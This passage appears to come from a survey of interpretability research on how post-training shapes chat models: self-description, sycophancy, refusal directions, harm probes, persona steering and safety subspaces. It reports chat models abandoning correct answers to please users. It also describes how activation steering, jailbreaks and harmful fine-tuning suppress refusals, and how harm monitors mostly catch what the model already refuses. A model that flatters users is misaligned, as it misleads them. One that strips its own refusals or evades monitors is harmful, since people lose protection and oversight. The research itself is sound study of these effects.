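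| Measure | Base, plain text | Chat, plain text | Chat, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Replies claiming feelings or experiences | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Strength of self-reference, from 0 to 2 | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

Switching from base to chat weights on plain text raised disclaimers by 24 points, and adding the template raised them by another 17, for a total of 41. Chat weights also made claims of feelings more common, but the template almost eliminated them. Without its template, Gemma 2 9B wrote of "a ceaseless river of data" flowing through and shaping it, but with the template it replied that it had no feelings or personal experiences.

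Maczan concludes that a model's descriptions of itself do not come only from its weights. But the template is just text, and it can probably trigger disclaimers only because post-training taught the model to respond to it that way. Without results for the base models inside the template, nobody can say how much the markers would have done on their own. The 17 points are therefore best understood as mostly an effect of Δ that appears only in the chat format. (The chat-only latent for questions about a model's own feelings, which Minder and colleagues found in Gemma, is also partly active on template tokens.)

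In three of the chat models, Maczan took the average activation with a disclaimer, subtracted the average without one, and added the resulting direction to the models' activations on plain text. Disclaimers rose from 33% to 53% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 75% in Gemma 2 9B, about the same as with the template. In Qwen2.5 7B they rose from 28% to 50%, compared with 40% with the template. A random direction of the same size had little effect in Llama and Gemma but lowered Qwen's rate by 25 points for unknown reasons, so the Qwen result is less certain. For this one habit, using the template is much like adding a fixed vector to the activations.

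### A vocabulary for self-reflection

The change in Qwen3-1.7B's answers to open questions such as "what fascinates you?" also involves words other than "philosophy". Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found "experience" in 15% of the base model's answers and 35% of the chat model's, and "understanding" in 16% and 34%. "Reality", "existence" and "meaning" rose from below 9% to between 25% and 31%. They interpret this as a sign that post-training amplified an existing way of writing. The word counts alone are weak support for this, since "experience" and "understanding" are common in all sorts of text. The comparison also mixes the effects of training and the template, so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest that giving the base model worked examples in a matching format would have been cleaner.

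An intervention gives better evidence. The team used a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model to find one direction linked to this vocabulary, then suppressed that direction in the chat model. On three introspective prompts, the share of answers with the vocabulary fell from 93% to 9%. The chat model's new habit therefore depends on a direction that its base model also uses. However, a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model is poorly suited to finding directions that post-training created. Marks and colleagues warn of a similar bias in the wider evidence, because researchers may find it easier to interpret representations that a chat model kept from pretraining.

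The vocabulary also differs between publishers. On the same kind of prompt, Gemma 2 2B mostly produced disclaimers and comparisons with humans, while Llama 3.1 8B wrote about science and the abilities of AI.

### How firmly a model holds its answer

Chat models sometimes drop a correct answer because a user suggests a wrong one. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that this depends on two things, how strongly the suggestion affects the model and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. They separated the two on multiple-choice questions, using 13 checkpoints from five families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. If p(own) is the probability of the model's own answer and p(other) that of the suggested one, then

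gap = log p(own) − log p(other)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

The gap, which measures firmness, is the difference between the two answers' *logits*, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The suggested answer wins only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose one model gives its own answer 60% and the suggested answer 30%, a gap of 0.7, while another gives them 98% and 1%, a gap of 4.6. The same push of 2 would change the first model's answer but not the second's.

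Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up by about two to twenty, depending on the model and dataset. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test changed by three points or less. This fits the overconfidence that Hu and colleagues found along the path from base to chat. Model size mattered much less. On plain text, the lead was 3.5 logits for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, compared with 5.0 for the 8-billion-parameter chat model.

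Yao and colleagues also ran every model with and without the chat template, including the combination that Maczan left out. The template changed the base models' leads by less than half a logit, except in Llama 3.1, where the lead fell by up to 1.3. The chat versions of Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 were about equally firm in both formats, differing by at most 1.4 logits in either direction, so their extra firmness doesn't depend on the template. The other two chat models were firmer with the template. Qwen2.5's lead rose from roughly 7–10 logits on plain text to 11–12, and Mistral's from 5–8 to 14–16. Since the template did so little to their base models, this extra firmness must also come from training, even though it appears only in the chat format.

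### Deferring to users

Much of a chat model's deference to suggestions was already present in its base model. Yao and colleagues varied who made a suggestion, how reliable they were and how forcefully they put it. They then compared the influence of ten pairs of suggestion types, such as a professor's statement and that of a stranger who is usually wrong. Across all the models and datasets, base and chat versions agreed on which suggestion had more influence in 196 of 200 cases. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, post-training made the differences in influence several times larger. It also seems to have added one distinction, because in a separate test on Llama and Qwen models of several sizes, only the chat versions clearly gave less weight to a source described as nearly always wrong.

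A different habit appeared when the user objected after the model had answered, writing "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" without giving a reason or another answer. The base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every post-trained model gave them up more often than its base did. The released chat models gave up their least firmly held answers more than half the time. The habit was already present after SFT. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3, while each later stage increased it in OLMo 2. When the user named a different answer instead, post-trained models switched to it on 61 to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly.

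This result is harder to interpret because the conversation test put the base models in a chat format they had not been trained on. OLMo 2's base model had to be left out because it stopped answering with a letter. The others may have kept their answers partly because they didn't treat the second message as an objection from a conversation partner.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that base models were more likely to give in. They tested Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B after each stage of training. The table shows the range across the three models.

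| Behaviour | Base | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer under pushback | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |
| Agrees with an opinion the user has stated | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |

The two studies may be compatible. Yang and colleagues escalated the pushback, adding claims of authority, reasons and finally citations. Base models' answers are not firm, so strong arguments could change more of them even if a bare objection does not. In the second row, each question had two options, so a model that ignored the user's views would agree with them about half the time. The base models agreed 71 to 72% of the time, a moderate tendency that post-training made much stronger.

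Researchers often blame preference training for sycophancy, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In this study, preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase, in the third row, came with SFT, which also produced most of the weight change in the Olmo models.

### Selecting a character or teaching new behaviour

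The evidence on the persona mostly favours selection. A few hundred thousand numbers were enough to bring out a working assistant, and the direction that separates the assistant from other roles already affects base models. The origin of the AI identity is less clear. Lu and colleagues think post-training added it, but the steered Qwen3 base model called itself an AI with its weights unchanged. Qwen3's newer pretraining text may explain the difference, or the steering vectors may have learned the identity from their training conversations.

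Giving in to an objection that gives no reasons and distrusting unreliable sources are the best candidates for behaviour that post-training adds. But a behaviour that a base model doesn't show in one test may still be easy to bring out in another. Training steering vectors on a base model and then objecting to its answers would help settle whether giving in is new. If the steered model gave in as chat models do, the habit would probably come with the assistant character, and post-training would not have had to teach it separately.

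If post-training mostly selects a character, Δ need not have a separate part for each habit. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it express a wish to harm people. When researchers looked for the cause of such changes in OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found that the latent with the strongest control over them was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Training on one habit had apparently shifted the whole character. Safe behaviour could arise the same way. If a model turned down some requests because a helpful professional would, those refusals would not require a weight change specific to refusal.

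## Refusal and the recognition of harmful requests

To refuse a request for help with a crime, a chat model has to recognise that the request is harmful, decide to refuse, and word the refusal. People often call all three "safety", but a model can do one without the others. It may recognise the harm and answer anyway, or refuse a harmless request. Two models can also refuse the same requests in different words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, found that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals used the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama 3.1 8B had its own stock phrase, while newer models vary their wording and give reasons.

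### What a probe can test

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that estimates one property from an activation h:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a direction, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples, or take w to be the difference between the average activations of two groups. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests tests recognition, while one trained on refused and answered requests tests the decision. In a well-behaved chat model the two sets of labels nearly coincide, so only harmful requests that it answers and harmless ones that it refuses can distinguish the probes. To detect the wording of a refusal, researchers usually search replies for phrases such as "I cannot".

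An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information that correlates with the labels, but not that the model uses this information or that it is about harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, notes that every prompt in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, ends with a full stop, while prompts in the harmless set Alpaca almost never do, so punctuation alone separates the two sets almost perfectly. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes also learn typical phrasings and trigger words. One probe's accuracy fell from over 99% on four sets of malicious prompts to between 18 and 37% on cleaned versions.

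A stronger test is to add a probe's direction to the activations and see how the reply changes. Even then, the direction may change the reply for a reason other than the one its label suggests.

### Refusal before post-training

Base models sometimes refuse too. A 2024 experiment tested the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and the first LLaMA 7B on 100 harmful requests, and counted replies that opened with a typical refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models 90%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a lower rate for the Llama 3.1 8B base model, 21%, but its refusals were selective, since it refused only 1% of harmless requests.

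Base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot output. ChatGPT's replies have spread across the web since its release, so newer pretraining data probably contain many of its refusals. Some model developers also add similar text themselves. Qwen2's pretraining data, for example, included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models.

The first LLaMA was pretrained on data from before ChatGPT, yet it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, often stating that it did not understand or could not help, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. Pythia 12B, also pretrained on older text, refused 13%. When the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused every harmful request, though often by claiming incompetence.

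Leaked chatbot transcripts therefore can't explain all refusals by base models, but they may well explain why newer base models refuse in a chatbot's style. The refusal counts for older models are also hard to interpret, because "Sorry, I don't know how to do that" is a common sentence online and a search for refusal phrases counts it as a refusal.

Newer base models differ widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, of 200 such requests, a Qwen base model refused 97.5%, a Llama one 47.5% and a Ministral one 29.5%, and suggests that safety-related pretraining data may be the reason. Developers can also deliberately teach refusal during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of dialogues in which one speaker declines a harmful request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflections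 on safety to pretraining text, which cut the success rate of attacks on the base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in a variant. If a base model already refuses 97.5% of direct requests, Δ can raise that rate only slightly, however much safety training its publisher did afterwards.

### Recognition before post-training

Base models seem to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more reliably than they refuse harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer trained probes on 12 small models from four families, each with a base model, its chat version, and a modified chat version that no longer refused. The training data were 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts with final punctuation removed. On new prompts, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one 98.2% of the time on average. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the probes detected 80% of harmful ones.

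The probes did about equally well on all three versions. In the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.2 families, a probe fitted to the base model worked almost as well on the chat model as one fitted to the chat model itself. In Gemma 3, however, post-training had rotated the harm direction by 73°, and the base model's probe caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the chat model at the same 1% false-alarm rate. A new probe fitted to the chat model worked well, so the model still encoded the information, but along a different direction.

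The probes also worked on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, which makes it less likely that they relied only on trigger words. But within the same chat model, the direction found using activations from all the tokens of the request was about 73° away from the one found using only the last token of the prompt. Llorente-Saguer therefore concludes that a probe finds a direction specific to the measurement, which may not be the feature the model uses.

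*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. In the corresponding base models, activations already align with this direction much more on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The paper suggests that safety training repurposes a representation the base model already has.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

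A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests could represent the harm, the coming refusal, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these possibilities using harmful requests that models accept and harmless requests that they refuse. It examines chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which belongs to the chat template.

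The model's activations grouped requests by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, and by whether the model refused them a few tokens later, at the end of the template. Harmful requests that the model answered had activations closer to those of other harmful requests at the first position, but closer to those of other answered requests at the second. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

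Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so the team needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", as if the model now classified making a cake as harmful, while adding the refusal direction left the answer at "No".

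The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because "No" is both the correct answer and a negative word of the kind found in refusals. The slides by Zhao and colleagues also show the test with a bomb instead of a cake. The correct answer is then "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction may therefore mostly promote negative words, whatever the question. When a reader raised a similar objection to the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the reply was that the direction might indeed produce refusal words without any broader concept of declining to answer. Of the three parts of safety, the direction may belong as much to the wording as to the decision.

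The harmfulness reading also has a weakness. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured a harm direction at the same point, the last token of the instruction. In 71 of 75 training runs, which token was in that position explained the readings. The cake test partly addresses this concern, since adding the direction changed the model's judgement, but it does not show that every reading along the direction measures harm.

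Separate directions can also carry signals that usually rise and fall together. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in the same way as Zhao and colleagues and found that the refusal signal followed the harm signal. Refused requests scored much higher than answered ones on both. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) likewise found that harm monitors did no better than the model's own behaviour when both raised the same number of false alarms. The two signals differ most clearly under unusual conditions. For some *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training, Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weak but the harm signal was strong. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests also left its harm signal largely unchanged. *HARC* (2026) also treats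 the two directions as separable, and trains models to couple them more tightly.

### What transfers between base and chat models

Du and colleagues compared base and chat models on four things: factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence.

Researchers located knowledge by moving activations from a true statement, such as one that places a city in the right country, into the processing of a false one, and recording where this changed the model's true-or-false answer. The maps for the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.98 or higher. Activations from the base model almost always changed the answer in the chat model too, but activations from the chat model often failed to do so in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to have kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

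The direction that separates true from false statements barely changed between the base and chat models. On six datasets, a truthfulness probe from the Llama base model classified the chat model's activations with an accuracy within 4 percentage points of the chat model's own probe. Base and chat models also shared at least 8 of the top 10 neurons thought to control how evenly a model spreads its probability. The shared neurons had nearly the same properties in both models, so they don't explain why chat models are overconfident.

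The refusal directions of the base and chat models, by contrast, had very low cosine similarity. The table shows how often post-trained models refused harmless requests when the team added the refusal direction from either the post-trained model itself or its base model.

| Model | Nothing added | Own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version | 0% | 100% | 8% |
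| Llama 3.1 8B, Ai2's SFT version | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat version | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction, and that the base model's direction has little effect on the post-trained model. Transfer from chat models to base models works much better. In the 2024 experiment, refusal directions from the chat models raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88%.

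Part of the asymmetry may come from the prompts. The truthfulness prompts had the same form for every model. For refusal, the chat models received their official templates, while the Llama base model received plain "User" and "Assistant" labels and the Gemma base model a modified template. The team also took the Llama directions from different token positions. Only the Qwen base model received essentially the same markers as its chat version, and its direction transferred better than the Gemma and Llama directions. Qwen's pretraining on instruction data could also explain this result, but matching the formats would make the test fairer.

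The 85% for Ai2's model shows that the format can't be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues suggest that SFT makes a model prone to refusing and that later preference training reduces this tendency. But Meta did not train its chat model from Ai2's SFT checkpoint, so the gap could equally come from differences between Meta's and Ai2's data.

The base model already has much of what a chat model needs to recognise harmful requests, and it also tends to refuse them, though less reliably. Δ probably strengthens the connection between recognising harm and refusing, particularly at the template tokens, and gives refusals their usual wording. The evidence for this connection is indirect because Zhao and colleagues studied only chat models, so their tests don't show whether a base model separates harm and refusal in the same way.

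### One direction or several

Chat models also decline harmless requests, such as questions that lack necessary information or assume that the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, unsupported tasks and incomplete questions. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to orthogonal. The safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or abilities.

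Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced, such as a reference to policy or a request for clarification. The team describes them as one shared control with different styles. It found a matching pattern in the models' latents, with some common to many kinds of refusal and others specific to a few.

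Overlap between the directions can explain part of this. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, moving 10 units along one also moves the activation 5 units along the other, so a strong enough push along any of them will raise whatever they have in common. The method also favours similar results, because the team chose the strength of each push partly to make the model refuse at least 90% of harmful requests.

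Suppressing refusal distinguished the directions better than inducing it. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety-related direction, safety refusals mostly disappeared, but the models still declined about 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. A single direction may therefore describe well how to make a model refuse more, without capturing everything that leads it to refuse. The weight changes in Δ that make a model refuse dangerous requests probably overlap with those that make it admit it cannot see a picture.

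### Does refusal depend on the persona?

The character a model plays can affect its refusals even when the request stays the same. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that assigning personas in the prompt significantly changed the refusal rates of almost all the models tested. In the ICML workshop paper *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) looked for where this happens inside the model.

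One study extracted a direction for a "compliant" persona in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B and tested it on 313 harmful prompts. The direction lowered Llama's refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6% and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. Fewer refusals did not always mean harmful answers, since 42% of Llama's replies bypassed refusal and 56% were incoherent or only partly responsive.

Zhong and Li then tried to restore refusal in Llama. Adding the refusal direction at an early layer left the refusal rate at 2.6%, but adding it at two late layers raised it to 65.5%. They propose that the model first detects harm and then forms a refusal signal, and that a compliant persona in the late layers leaves this signal in place but stops it from reaching the reply.

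Their main evidence is that refusal returned to 96.8% when they removed the persona component from the activations, while removing a random direction changed nothing. But they removed the component at the same layer where they had added it, so this largely undid the addition. Removing it two layers later is a better test, because by then the model had already processed the altered activations. Refusal still recovered to 85.9%, which suggests that the persona component was suppressing refusal. The success of late additions is less conclusive, since a direction that only promotes refusal words would also work best close to the output.

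Zhong and Li also argue that the persona direction does not just cancel the refusal direction, because the cosine between them was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But even with a small negative cosine, adding a long enough vector can substantially reduce the refusal component. A compliant persona is also an unusually favourable case, because complying is close to the opposite of refusing. The same effect from a persona with no obvious connection to compliance would be more informative.

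The experiment nevertheless supports part of the persona view of post-training. It doesn't show that the persona is enough to produce refusals, since in the proposed account an earlier stage forms the refusal signal. But if refusal depends on the persona, a method that preserves only the refusal direction could still leave a model that no longer refuses.

### Safety side effects of steering

Steering a model towards a trait unrelated to refusal can also change how often it gives unsafe replies. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for traits such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plain harmful requests, the share of unsafe replies usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak prompts, it rose by up to 57 points for some vectors and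 fell by up to 50 for others.

The meaning of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards coordination with other AIs, for example, made models safer. The overlap with the refusal direction predicted much more. For each vector v, the team measured how quickly the success rate of attacks changed with the steering strength, and fitted

change in attack success per unit of strength = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

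where r is the refusal direction. For one type of jailbreak, this explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. In the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B, it explained only 2%. Li and colleagues also found that taking the refusal component out of the vectors reduced their effect on safety.

A later paper with the same first author, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, reports that this correction is not enough. Their alternative learns which component to remove. It replaces a steering vector v with

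v* = v − (r̂ · v) r̂

and rescales the result to the original length. Here r̂ is a learned direction of length 1. Training chooses r̂ to restore refusals of harmful requests, with limits on how much the intended trait may change and on additional refusals of harmless requests. The table shows the average success rate of attacks over three traits and seven test conditions.

| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
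|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed from vector | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed from vector | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors had, on average, 88% to 113% of the original effect on the trait, depending on the model. The rate of false refusals hardly changed on ordinary requests, and rose to at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Li and Kasneci conclude that the harm steering does to safety can largely be separated from its benefit.

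With the correction, both steered Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering. The training objective rewards additional refusals as long as the other limits hold. In a test on Llama, dropping the limit on false refusals raised them by 13 points compared with the unsteered model, and dropping both limits raised them by 50 points.

Separating out the loss of safety therefore required a measure of what else had to stay the same. Removing one direction from a fixed vector is also much easier than finding the part of Δ responsible for refusal.

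## Whether safety has its own directions in the weights

Several methods for protecting chat models assume that safety occupies a small set of directions in the weights, a *safety subspace*. If it does, a developer could fine-tune a chat model on new data and remove only the changes that damage its safety. Safe LoRA derives this subspace from Δ. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the assumption on base and chat checkpoints of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, and found no evidence of such a subspace.

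### Projecting new training onto Δ

The test starts from the SVD of Δ for each weight matrix. The k strongest output directions become the columns of a matrix U_k, and

P = U_k U_kᵀ

projects onto them. Multiplying another weight change by P keeps the part along those k directions and deletes the rest. If someone fine-tunes the chat model further and this produces an update T, then

T = PT + (I − P)T

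where I is the identity matrix. Adding only PT to the chat model gives the *parallel* version, and adding only (I − P)T gives the *orthogonal* version. If the top directions of Δ held the model's safety, an update from harmful training should lie mostly in PT, and the orthogonal version should stay fairly safe.

The *energy-kept ratio* measures how much of an update lies along the chosen directions:

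E = ‖PT‖² / ‖T‖²

For example, if T has size 3 along those directions and size 4 at right angles to them, E is 9/25, or 36%.

The team used two controls. The first was k of Δ's singular directions, picked at random regardless of their strength. The second was the top k directions of a matrix of random numbers.

They fine-tuned each chat model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a collection of questions with safe and unsafe answers. They measured usefulness by the model's accuracy on school maths problems. To measure harmfulness, they had GPT-4o mini score the model's replies to the harmful instructions in AdvBench from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

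### The top directions strengthen both kinds of training

The energy-kept ratio rose linearly with k, at about the same rate for maths and harmful updates and across all three sets of directions. The harmful updates were therefore not concentrated in the top directions of Δ.

Changes along the top directions had more effect than changes along random ones. The table shows the results of giving the chat models only the part of each update that lies along a quarter of Δ's directions, either the strongest quarter or a random one.

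| Model | Maths, chat → fine-tuned | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harm, chat → fine-tuned | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
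| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are simply the ones where any change has a large effect, and that they amplify useful and harmful training equally.

The word "equally" overstates the results. The top quarter of directions raised harmfulness more than the random quarter did in all five models, but its advantage in maths is clear only in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. In the other three models, the two quarters differ by one point in maths, which could easily be chance on a test of about 1,300 problems. In Qwen2.5 7B, the top quarter produced about a third of the rise in harmfulness and no gain in maths, although half of the directions raised the maths score by two points. The results are evidence against a subspace that holds only safety, but the top directions may still matter somewhat more for safety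 than for maths.

The team also lacked a useful control, the top directions of an unrelated update, such as one from training on code. Those directions might amplify maths and harm just as well, which would show that Δ's directions are not special even as sensitive ones.

### Filtering a mixed update

In practice, harmful examples are more likely to appear in an otherwise useful dataset. The team therefore also fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers. This raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harm score from 1.30 to 1.96. For Llama 2 7B, accuracy rose from 20% to 30% and the harm score from 1.74 to 3.08.

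They then removed the top directions of Δ from the mixed update, and usefulness and harmfulness fell together. Removing these directions lowered maths accuracy more than removing random ones did, while reducing harmfulness at a similar rate, so the supposed safety directions were a worse filter than random directions.

The tables for this experiment seem to show the opposite operation, since their captions describe projecting onto the directions and the scores rise with the number of directions, but they still support the conclusion. With a random half of the directions, Llama 2 7B kept six points of its ten-point gain in maths but only about a quarter of the rise in harmfulness. With the strongest half, it kept five points and slightly more of the rise in harmfulness. Discarding part of the update improved the balance between usefulness and safety in this model, but using Δ to choose the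 part did not improve it further.

Two simpler explanations don't seem to account for the results. In the two smaller Qwen models, scores on a broad knowledge test hardly changed under any of the projections, and the models refused 3 to 6% of harmless requests throughout. Projecting one layer at a time did not separate safety from usefulness either.

### Comparing the updates with each other

A safety subspace might exist somewhere other than in the top directions of Δ. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared updates directly. For each update, they took the fewest leading directions that hold a chosen share of its squared size. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are these directions for two updates, with k₁ and k₂ columns, then

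overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 for subspaces at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Two random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space have an overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d on average. In a 100-dimensional space, two random planes have an overlap of about 0.02, while two planes that share one direction and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5.

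The harmful fine-tuning update overlapped more with the maths update than with −Δ, the change that turns the chat model back into the base model, even though harmful fine-tuning undoes safety training. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the overlap between the harmful update and −Δ was not the largest in any layer of any model.

This may reflect how the team trained the models more than it reflects safety. The maths and harmful updates started from the same checkpoint and used the same training settings, whereas Δ came from a publisher's much longer post-training. Altaf's control with scrambled preference labels suggests that a common starting point and similar text can produce overlap without a common purpose. Comparing two harmful updates from unrelated datasets would show how much overlap a shared purpose adds. Low overlap is also hard to interpret, because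 Qin and colleagues trained two versions of a model on identical examples and found that the weight changes were nearly unrelated.

### Starting from safety training alone

Because Δ includes much besides safety, the team also fine-tuned two Llama base models only on the safe answers in BeaverTails and used the resulting weight difference in place of Δ. The pattern stayed the same, but the largest overlap was now between the safety update and the maths update, which is surprising because the safe and unsafe answers came from the same collection.

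But the training did not make these models safe. The harm score fell from 4.13 to 3.41 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 4.27 to 3.54 for Llama 2 7B, while Meta's chat versions score 2.80 and 1.74. Later harmful fine-tuning raised the scores only to 3.79 and 3.84. Because these updates contained little safety to find, the repeat adds less support than it seems to. The team also trained Llama 3.2 1B with DPO on safety preferences and found the same pattern.

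The Qwen models have a similar weakness. Qwen2.5 7B scores 1.90 as a base model and 1.30 as a chat model, so its Δ makes only a small difference on this test. Llama 2 7B is a much better case because its Δ has the largest measurable effect on safety, lowering the score from 4.27 to 1.74. The top quarter of Δ's directions produced 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for a random quarter. For maths, the figures were 40% and 30%. Relative to a random quarter, the top quarter therefore contributed somewhat more to harmfulness than to maths, but the comparison is rough because the maths gain was only ten points.

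### What a ranking by size can miss

The experiments cover linear subspaces ranked mostly by size, which may be a poor guide to safety. Nakamura found that the order of the singular values did not match their effect on refusal. In the Olmo models, the top directions of Δ would mostly reflect SFT, even if preference training had taught the models much of their refusal behaviour.

The projection P also restricts only the output side of each matrix. Safety training might instead differ from other training in the inputs it affects. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) uses roughly this idea to protect safety. It computes a projector from a few hundred prompts, which prevents fine-tuning from shifting the activations on harmful requests. After fine-tuning, the harm score was 3.6% with the projector and 52.0% without it, while accuracy on the new task was almost the same (28.0% and 28.6%).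 This suggests that a developer can protect safety without first finding a safety subspace in Δ, although the projector does not locate safety in the weights.

Other researchers accept that safety overlaps with other abilities in the ordinary coordinates of the weights, and look for coordinates that separate them better. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) argues mathematically that, under its assumptions, sparse autoencoder features can reveal a safety subspace almost exactly, while a direct search always leaves some error. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) rewrites the weights to give safety and new tasks more separate components.

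Ponkshe and colleagues also tested activations and found that maths prompts and harmful prompts activate overlapping subspaces, which sometimes overlap more than those of two sets of harmful prompts. But groups with overlapping subspaces can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose both groups spread widely from left to right, with the harmful prompts slightly above a line and the harmless ones slightly below it. Their strongest directions would be the same, yet height alone would separate them perfectly. Llorente-Saguer used probes to find such a separation in small models. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusal in a given model, but claim that this does not amount to a stable subspace that holds only safety.

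Searches for individual safety weights have had similar problems. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) ran each of four published methods for finding "safety regions" on ten datasets of harmful requests. They measured overlap by dividing the number of components that appeared in all ten regions by the number that appeared in at least one. For individual weights in Llama 2 7B, the overlap was 0.29 to 0.42 with one scoring rule and 0.57 to 0.72 with another. After they removed weights that also mattered for ordinary requests, it dropped to 0.17 to 0.24 and 0.27 to 0.35. They could not reproduce the method that looks for whole safety layers.

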